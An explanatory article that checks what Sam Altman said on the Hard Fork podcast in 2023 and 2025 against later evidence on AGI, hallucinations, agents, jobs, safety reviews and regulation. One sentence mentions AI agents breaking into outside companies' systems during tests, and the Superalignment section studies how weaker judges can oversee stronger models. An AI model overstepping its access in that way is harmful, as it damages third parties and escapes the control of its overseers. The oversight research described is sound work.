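# Sam Altman on the Hard Fork Podcast in November 2023 and June 2025: What He Said and What Happened

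## The two interviews and how their claims can be checked

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He has given two long interviews to *Hard Fork*, a weekly technology podcast from the New York Times. The first took place on 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board fired him. The second was a live taping in San Francisco on 24 June 2025. Brad Lightcap, who ran OpenAI's business side as chief operating officer, joined him for it.

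The hosts were Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, and Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter *Platformer* and worked on the podcast as an independent contractor. They came up with the show in 2021, when they expected to cover cryptocurrency, and named it after a hard fork, a change of rules that splits a blockchain in two. Roose, in *Leaving The Times*, dates the launch to October 2022. ChatGPT came out a few weeks later, and AI soon became the show's main subject. Roose counts two interviews with Altman, not including an appearance earlier in 2023 that Altman shared with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

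Roose and Newton left *Hard Fork* in September 2026, and their last episode was on 18 September. Newton (2026), in *What was Hard Fork?*, called it the show's "final episode", but The New York Times kept the name, and the show has had a guest host, Max Read, since October. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*, describe the pair's next project, a twice-weekly AI show called *Machine Gods*.

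In both conversations the hosts asked Altman about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In 2023 Newton defined it for him as AI able to do any cognitive task a human can. Definitions vary, so whether AGI has arrived depends partly on which one is used. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 to make sure AGI benefits everyone. In 2023 the non-profit's board could still fire the chief executive.

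### The firing and the return

In November 2023 OpenAI offered ChatGPT free or by subscription and charged developers for access to the underlying models. Earlier that month it had announced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users could build. The day after the interview, Altman spoke for the company at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders in San Francisco. Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, called this his last appearance as OpenAI's chief executive, but he later returned to the job.

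The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November. In a statement OpenAI (2023) posted that day, the board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no example. Roose and Newton had recorded their interview two days earlier, so nothing Altman told them was a reply to the charge.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" on Altman's return, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). He was formally reinstated on 29 November, the date of Metz's report *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (2023), so a chronology may give either day. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor named the directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo. Of the three, only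 D'Angelo had sat on the board that fired Altman.

The new board then hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later alleged that he had misinformed the board about safety processes. The charge of 17 November concerned what Altman told his own directors, so it isn't evidence that any particular public claim of his is false, though it is a reason to check those claims carefully.

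### The live taping

On 27 December 2023, six weeks after the first interview, the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The lawsuit was still going on when Altman next sat down with Roose, a Times employee.

OpenAI had also become a much busier company by June 2025. Paying ChatGPT users could choose o3, a reasoning model, which is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI was also selling programming agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Newton's column about the evening, lists a $6.5 billion deal for designer Jony Ive's start-up, a $200 million deal with the Pentagon and a partnership with the toymaker Mattel.

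Nearly 700 people filled the SF Jazz Center for the podcast's first taping in front of an audience. The hosts opened the show with their disclosures. Newton's boyfriend, by 2026 his fiancé, worked at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and Roose worked for the Times. These ties matter because most of what anyone knows about what happened backstage comes from the two hosts.

The hosts planned to talk alone for five or six minutes before the guests came on. They would thank their families and go over OpenAI's recent news, and one of them would explain that he had no part in the lawsuit and could not discuss it. Backstage, Altman asked for interesting questions only. "I don't strike first, but I do strike back," he told Newton.

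Altman and Lightcap then walked on minutes before their cue and sat down. One of them said, perhaps as a joke, that staff had sent them out. The hosts disputed this when they introduced the episode on Hard Fork, calling the entrance a "power move" and saying that nobody backstage had told the guests to go on.

As the hosts began their list of headlines, Altman asked whether they were going to talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". He meant the Times's demand, in its lawsuit, that OpenAI keep chat logs even where users had asked it to delete them. He pressed both hosts for their personal opinions of the case, but they declined to give any. He apologised by email that night. Newton describes the email in Platformer as a nice note in which Altman admitted taking "the joke" a bit too far. On the podcast, the hosts quoted him as calling himself "such an asshole".

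Newton had planned to ask how Altman had changed as a leader since 2023, but ran out of time. Altman therefore does not discuss his firing in either interview.

### The transcripts

The available transcripts of both episodes are machine-generated, and the 2025 one has no speaker labels. Some of the errors affect the meaning. Altman told the hosts that he had lost some faith in policymakers' ability to keep up with technology and, according to Newton in Platformer, added that "jaded isn't the right word". The transcript has "Jade, it's quite the right word", the opposite of what he meant. In a passage about the labour market, unemployment goes "down" and then, after a stray full stop, "up".

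The missing speaker labels are a separate problem, because two executives with different jobs were on that stage and sometimes took turns within one answer. A reader can often, but not always, work out who spoke from the question or the line that follows. Anyone who quotes either interview should check the wording and the speaker against the recording, and cite the episode itself. This is easy enough for 2025, since the hosts put the whole show on the podcast's YouTube channel, where viewers can see who is talking.

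### Four kinds of statement

Altman and Lightcap made forecasts, described the present, promised things on OpenAI's behalf and passed value judgements. Different evidence counts against each.

Forecasts are usually hard to prove wrong because they lack a clear deadline. Lightcap described business in an age of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields) as one person starting a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but he gave no date. One such company would confirm his claim, but its absence in any given year would not refute it. Altman's guess that his child would have more human friends than AI friends over a lifetime does have an end point, though a distant one. Neither man put a probability on anything that evening, so there is no good way to score whether their confidence was about right.

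Claims about the present have to be checked against evidence from the time they were made. Altman told the hosts, "We don't have a super intelligence in the basement," and only OpenAI's internal records from June 2025 could show otherwise. A far stronger model in 2026 would not disprove his claim. Lightcap said that OpenAI had yet to see any evidence of businesses replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Even if later job figures contradict what a listener concluded from this, the remark could still have been true when he made it.

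A speaker has at least some control over whether his company keeps a promise, so a broken promise counts against him more than a wrong forecast does. One of the hosts complained that o3 lied more than earlier models. False statements that a model presents as fact are usually called hallucinations. The answer, apparently Altman's, included a description, a promise and a forecast. The description was that things had become "a little bit worse" between OpenAI's earlier model o1 and o3, which test results from 2025 can settle. The promise was that OpenAI would make it "much better in the next version", and the forecast was that the host would probably be very happy with the result. He added that OpenAI had been at an early stage in learning how to align reasoning models, which means making them behave as their users and society intend. The promise is the easiest of these to hold him to because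 "the next version" sets a rough deadline, but "much better" still needs a measure, and a fair critic would pick one that existed before the next model came out.

Events can't refute a value judgement. Altman called privacy in AI "extremely important" to get right, and someone who disagrees has to argue the point. If OpenAI turned out to be careless with its users' data, that would count against Altman's sincerity, or against the company by its own standard, but not against the judgement itself. A judgement can also depend on a factual premise. When Altman jabbed at the Times, he assumed that the paper wanted the logs because it did not care about privacy. That assumption may be wrong because, as Newton pointed out in Platformer, the paper had an obvious use for ChatGPT's outputs as evidence.

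### A worked example: Meta's recruiting

When the hosts interviewed Altman and Lightcap in June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, was trying to hire away OpenAI's researchers. The hosts raised this first, and the guests joked about it. When a host asked whether Zuckerberg really believed in superintelligence or was only saying so to recruit people, one guest replied, "I think he believes he's super intelligent." A host cheered Lightcap on immediately afterward, which suggests that the line was his. The host then said the recruiting did not seem to have shaken their confidence, and one of the two answered, "We're feeling good," though the transcript does not show which.

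Within days, news broke that Meta had hired at least four people from OpenAI. Platformer reported that they included three researchers from the Zurich office and Trapit Bansal, a reinforcement learning specialist who had helped build o1. Newton wrote that Meta's efforts might have been harder to dismiss on stage if he and Roose had known about the hires.

The executives' literal words are almost entirely consistent with the departures that became public later in the week, since "We're feeling good" describes a state of mind on 24 June. Newton sums up the exchange as the executives playing down fears that Zuckerberg would poach too many of their top researchers. That is fair to the tone, but it adds a forecast that nobody on stage had stated. No one had given a number or a date, or said how many departures would be too many.

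Meta's campaign had persuaded at least four people to leave OpenAI, including one who had helped build its first reasoning model. Their departures do refute the impression a listener could easily have formed, that the campaign was a bit of a joke and was getting nowhere.

Neither Newton's column nor the episode shows what Altman and Lightcap knew that evening. Researchers rarely decide overnight to join a competitor, so some of the four may well have already given notice, or at least been in talks. If either man knew of this, the breezy answer misled the audience even though it contained no false statements.

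Four names are also a poor measure of how much OpenAI lost. Measuring the loss would require comparing the number of researchers who left over a longer period with the size of the research staff and the number of people OpenAI hired in the same months. To get an answer they could check later, the hosts might have asked how many researchers OpenAI expected to lose to Meta by the end of the year.

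## AGI, products and jobs: what the models would do

In the 2023 interview, Altman called AGI a "ridiculous and meaningless" term and said he did not expect people to agree on a milestone for its arrival. But under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its biggest investor, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so someone had to be able to determine when that happened.

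*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause back to 2019. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the definition Newton gave Altman in that the systems must outperform people rather than match them, but looser in that they only have to do so at "most" work. The charter's definition is also hard to apply in a contract. Willison cites a December 2024 report in The Information that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion. Whether a system counted as AGI would then depend on how much profit it could make rather than on how capable it was.

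Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). The companies then revised their deal. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed one. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

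The panel's role in those payments lasted six months. In the April 2026 revision, OpenAI agreed to pay Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake had tried a profit threshold and then a panel before writing a contract that didn't depend on defining AGI. That is good evidence for Altman's forecast that people would not agree on any milestone.

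### The next decade with Microsoft

The revisions can also be used to check what Altman said about Microsoft in June 2025. The hosts asked him about reports that OpenAI executives had considered complaining to the government about Microsoft's conduct. Altman admitted to "points of tension" but said he had just had a "super nice call" with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and that their calls were about "what the next decade together looks like". One of the hosts called this a non-denial denial, then said he was kidding.

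At the time, the contract ran to 2030 and made Microsoft's Azure the only cloud through which developers could reach OpenAI's models, as Microsoft (2025) had confirmed that January. Four months after the taping, Microsoft took a stake of about 27 percent in the restructured OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The April 2026 deal ended Microsoft's exclusivity, which let OpenAI pursue deals with rivals such as Amazon, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Amazon had already said it planned to invest $50 billion. By June, Microsoft was building its own frontier models, according to Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026).

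Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion for the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. So Altman was right that the two companies were not about to break up. It is unknown whether the partnership will last a decade, since Microsoft's licence expires in 2032, about three years short of that.

### What Altman said about AGI in 2026

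Altman still uses the term despite his low opinion of it. Early in 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days later that he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He added that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". In New Delhi that February, he said AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

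He was more specific in July on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, which 龙 transcribed in Chinese in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Altman said that models still could not learn continuously in real time or carry out complex physical tasks on their own. Only the first of these limits counts against AGI under Newton's definition, which covers cognitive tasks and excludes robots. Altman also said that in 2019 he and his colleagues would have called the models of 2026 AGI.

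OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, if a personal blog quotes him correctly (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). He had told Roose and Newton almost exactly the same thing in 2023.

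### Newton's textbooks and new mathematics

In 2023, Altman compared language models with Isaac Newton to explain their limits in science. Newton read textbooks, and models similarly learn from what other people have written. But Newton then invented calculus, which was not in the textbooks, and the models of 2023 could do nothing of the kind. Altman concluded that OpenAI needed models that could reason better, and that building them would take new research ideas.

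OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in preview ten months later, in September 2024. It trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for lines of reasoning that end in correct answers. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 percent. Altman was therefore right about what was missing, but he was partly describing work OpenAI already meant to do. In the July 2026 interview he recalled that once OpenAI had GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, its researchers were confident that they could get reasoning to work.

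By June 2025 he was bolder, telling the hosts that years of extreme progress were "pretty much on lock" and that models would become capable of "meaningful science, meaningful AI research". He gave no date, but evidence was available 15 months later. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. They proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

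In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, traced the withdrawals to a sign error. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate so far. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it made no reported progress on most of them. Even so, the results are meaningful science by ordinary standards. On AI research, OpenAI told reporters that other models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training.

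Inventing calculus is different from solving problems that others have chosen. Mathematicians had already posed the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI chose the 4,000 others. Newton had no such list, and he invented a method that people went on to use for problems he had never thought of. The 2026 proofs show that models can go well beyond their textbooks, but it will take longer to see whether any of the methods in the proofs are useful for new problems.

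Altman's own test was novel physics, and a theorem about the equations of fluid flow is mathematics. A better candidate is *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026). Gluons are the particles that hold quarks together, and physicists had generally assumed that one class of gluon interactions could not happen. The paper shows that it can when the particles line up in a particular way. The physicists worked out simple cases by hand, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the general formula from them, and another OpenAI model proved it. OpenAI's models therefore passed Altman's test in February 2026, with human help, if novel physics means a new result within an accepted theory, but this result falls far short if it means a new theory of nature.

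### Did the models stop making things up?

Altman said in 2023 that "the next model will just hallucinate much less." This is hard to score because OpenAI didn't publish SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions, until October 2024. On that test, GPT-4o, the flagship model of mid-2024, gave wrong answers 61 percent of the time and o1 gave them 44 percent of the time, so the improvement came roughly a year after he spoke.

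The trend then partly reversed. OpenAI's published results for o3 show an error rate of 51 percent on SimpleQA. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about public figures, the rate about doubled, from 16 percent for o1 to 33 percent for o3. Altman understated this increase when he told the hosts that things had become "a little bit worse". The transcript does not label speakers, so it is slightly uncertain that the remark was his, but *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Calls Microsoft Partnership ‘Wonderfully Good,’ Criticizes NYT’s Data Demand* (Ticong, 2025) also attributes it to him.

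Altman promised that the next version would be "much better". GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and made far fewer factual errors than o3 when it could search the web, but only slightly fewer when it relied on memory. On a sample of real ChatGPT questions, with search available, OpenAI found factual errors in 4.8 percent of GPT-5's answers when the model reasoned first, against 22 percent of o3's. On SimpleQA, without search, the error rate was 40 percent for GPT-5 and 46 percent for o3 (lower than the earlier o3 figure because OpenAI had re-tested the model). Most people use ChatGPT with search, so for them Altman kept his promise.

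An outside test published that November had similar results. In *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis (2025) asked models hard factual questions and subtracted wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. On a scale from minus 100 to 100, the best model scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so these scores are weak evidence about Astra.

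### Agents that work overnight

When OpenAI announced GPTs in November 2023, it presented them as a first step toward agents. Most GPTs were a set of instructions and some uploaded files, and did nothing until a user typed. In June 2025 Altman said he wanted many copies of o3 running all the time, reading his messages and coming up with ideas. He would wake up to a drafted reply to every email that had arrived overnight, and send or edit each one. He was firm that he did not want to go to sleep and have o3 "just start taking actions for me".

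OpenAI shipped part of this within three months. In September 2025 it launched Pulse for subscribers to its most expensive plan. Pulse does research overnight and presents the results in the morning, and users can connect it to their email and calendar. The hosts had also pointed out that agents were good at programming but had made less progress elsewhere. Astra greatly narrows that gap. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes a model that works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person would. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Agents with such broad access can also do damage, and some have broken into outside companies' systems during tests.

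The full overnight assistant still seems to be a wish. In July 2026 Altman described it again in much the same terms, as an assistant that would listen to his meetings, watch his screen and think while he slept. A month later he told the podcaster David Senra that he still clicked through his email and kept to-do lists as he had for 20 years, even though Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, could do much of this for him. In 虎嗅's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of that interview, he blames mainly the product and compares AI to smartphones before the iPhone. Most office workers probably haven't changed how they do their email either, given that the head of OpenAI hasn't.

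He may also be less insistent now on approving each action. *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, Core Memory's summary of a joint interview with Altman and Brockman, describes a "personal AGI" that has learned its user's taste and books a concert ticket without first getting approval.

The device that OpenAI is designing with Jony Ive, formerly Apple's head of design, is not on sale. In 2025 Lightcap said it would depend less on a screen and more on awareness of its surroundings. A host said it sounded a lot like Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Altman asked for patience because "hardware is really hard", and set no deadline. In February 2026 OpenAI told a court in a trademark case that it would not ship a first device before the end of February 2027. Altman has therefore broken no promise about the device, and nobody outside the company can judge its quality yet.

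### Entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. When the hosts asked Altman and Lightcap about the first prediction a month later, both rejected it. Lightcap said there was "no evidence" of wholesale replacement, citing OpenAI's work with "every business under the sun". He thought companies were more worried about the employee of 30 years who did routine work and would not learn the new tools. Altman expected real pain from job losses and faster change than with earlier technologies, but he thought society's inertia would slow things down and entry-level workers would "do the best here".

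Two months later, three Stanford economists published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment across age groups within them from late 2022 to July 2025. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, after the economists allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm. Among software developers of that age, it fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

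A 13 percent relative decline is not wholesale replacement, so Lightcap's literal claim holds. But the pattern by age is the opposite of what he and Altman described on stage. The decline affected young workers, who were supposed to be the most fluent with the tools, rather than their older colleagues.

Critics doubt that AI caused the decline. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose sharply, which would hurt new applicants first. The decline also began soon after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have reorganised around it. The Stanford group addressed part of this criticism by excluding technology firms and computing jobs, and the pattern remained. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, found no discernible disruption in the mix of occupations across the US economy 33 months after ChatGPT's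 release. Both findings can be right, because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force.

By late 2026 unemployment was far below Amodei's range. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) gives a rate of 4.0 percent. White-collar work looks weaker. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to companies not hiring, rather than to layoffs, and name AI only as a possible cause. Unemployment can stay low despite such a shortfall if graduates take other work or stop looking.

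The earliest date in Amodei's forecast, May 2026, passed without anything like the loss of half of entry-level jobs. The latest is May 2030, so it is too early to say whether he or the executives who rejected his forecast were right. Altman has not changed his mind. In July 2026 he said he was not a jobs doomer at all, because human skills complement AI and people prefer to deal with people. He had been less reassuring in February. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported him saying that AI would soon do a chief executive's job better than "certainly me".

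### One-person companies and an AGI that matters less

Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs, is probably the closest case so far to Lightcap's one-person company with billions in revenue. The New York Times profiled it in April 2026. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, had one employee, his brother. The company took in about $401 million in 2025 and projected $1.8 billion for 2026. Outside firms supply the doctors and pharmacies, so much of the labour is on other companies' payrolls.

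Altman's own examples are far smaller. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* describes one from September 2026, in which a person used an older model to write a program and found 50 buyers for it at roughly $500 a month. If each buyer paid that, the business made about $300,000 a year, and it would take more than 3,000 such businesses to reach $1 billion.

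In 2023 Altman also said that AGI would matter "less than we think", a view he has often repeated. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2024 he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", Heath reported for The Verge. Later he suggested that it might already have passed with little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. In the interview with Senra he admitted that GPT-4 had led him to expect a fast upheaval in the software industry, and that he had underestimated how long people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same way.

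An unemployment rate of 4.0 percent fits his view. But the claim is about what happens once AGI exists, so someone who thinks it doesn't exist yet can say the claim hasn't been tested. The loose definition of AGI also makes the claim easier to defend. If AGI means whatever model is best in a year when life went on much as before, then AGI will always have mattered less than people thought.

Altman sounded less sure of it in the autumn of 2026. On the day OpenAI released Astra, he told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". In October he told John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that AI companies had not done a great job of explaining why the technology was worth its potential downsides. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he said the public hears the industry promising a new industrial revolution,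 perhaps worse than the last one, that will leave them with no job and no control over their future.

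## Safety research, regulation and users in distress

In November 2023 Altman told the hosts that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 heavily before releasing it and that none of its capabilities had been a complete surprise. Former directors and executives have since accused him of misinforming them about safety reviews in that period.

### Testing and candour

OpenAI's published documents support the claim about testing. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, and in that time had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour. The claim about surprises is harder to check, since only people inside OpenAI know what surprised them. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI was more cautious than Altman. It predicted the model's score on some programming problems from the scores of much smaller models, but wrote that other abilities remained hard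 to predict.

In 2022 Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India through Bing before it had been approved by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviews models before release. Microsoft first denied this and then admitted it, according to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, later testified that the model itself had posed no great risk. She was concerned about the precedent, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, because she wanted people to follow safety processes reliably as models grew more powerful. Altman's claim is therefore accurate for the public launch but leaves out the test in India.

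The more serious accusations concern what he told colleagues. Helen Toner said on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* that he had misinformed the board about safety processes "on multiple occasions". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* describes an example from The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman. In late 2022, he allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. The date suggests that the model was GPT-4.

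Those accounts were unsworn, but sworn testimony followed in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the company to trial in Oakland for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether that was true, she said "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, according to TechYes (2026).

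According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Molo asked an expert on non-profit governance to assume this was true, which is not evidence that it was. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo nine days before the first *Hard Fork* interview, so if Molo is right, Altman vouched for OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 shortly after releasing its successor without a safety review.

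Another witness, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired Altman, testified that the board had doubted whether it could trust what he told it.

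Some of these witnesses, including Murati, now compete with OpenAI. But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), and she called her criticism "completely management related". Sutskever signed the staff letter asking for Altman's return and later explained that he had wanted to save the company. Since both backed Altman's return, it is hard to attribute their testimony to a simple grudge.

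Told that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he misled or deceived people, Altman said he did not know what they had said but did not agree. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice. When Molo asked if he always told the truth, he answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

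The trial did not settle who was right. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the case. The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), and Musk's claims were about charity and money rather than Altman's truthfulness. WilmerHale's finding that product safety had not driven the firing does not clear Altman of the charge either, because a chief executive can misreport a review of a safe model. Murati's account is the strongest evidence against him because it is sworn, specific and about something she says she checked at the time.

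### Superalignment

Altman also promised the hosts that they would soon see a first result from Superalignment, the team OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more capable than humans. He kept that promise a month after the interview, when the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

The paper deals with a problem in how companies train models. People judge a model's answers, and the model learns from their judgements. This stops working once the model is so capable that its judges can't tell good answers from bad ones. No such model existed to experiment on, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human judge. They first trained the small model on a task using correct answers. It then labelled new examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the researchers trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels. Finally they compared the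 result with the same strong model trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best possible score − supervisor's score)

Say the weak supervisor scores 60 percent and the strong model could reach 90 percent if trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75 percent after training on the supervisor's answers instead, it has recovered half of the gap. It would have recovered none if it had just copied the supervisor's mistakes.

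GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on a set of language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The share rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for sticking to its own confident answers where it disagreed with the supervisor. But simple training on the weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. This is discouraging because companies use this kind of prediction to train chatbots to behave well.

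The experiment may also overstate how well the method works. GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, so the weak labels may only have brought out abilities it already had. No such text will exist for the most advanced abilities of a model that surpasses all humans. In later theoretical work, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak supervisor must be reasonably accurate and good at estimating when it is likely to be wrong, and that a strong model trained for too long starts to learn its supervisor's errors.

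The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that the team never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

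The promise gave OpenAI some leeway. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had in mid-2023, a total that later purchases soon far exceeded, and the four years run until July 2027. OpenAI could say that the deadline has not passed, but that is a weak defence because it closed the team that was supposed to use the computing power.

Within weeks OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its leaders, to make recommendations on all its projects (Fortune, 2024). He left the committee that September, and it became a body of outside directors. It reviews safety decisions but does not replace a research team. In October OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team and moved the staff to other teams, according to Fortune. Campbell testified that she left because she saw no opportunity to do the work she wanted to do. Under cross-examination she also said that OpenAI's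 approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, though she called this speculative.

### What should trigger regulation

In 2023 Altman wanted regulation to cover only frontier models, the most capable ones, and to depend on what a model could do in tests rather than on how much computing power was used to train it. Governments based their rules on computing power instead. Two weeks before the interview, President Biden had ordered companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure that autumn in SB 53, its law on frontier models.

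That threshold has become less useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule based only on each model's training total would miss them. A computing threshold is still practical in one way, because a company can work out before training whether a model will cross it, but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. But Altman was right that computing power would be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

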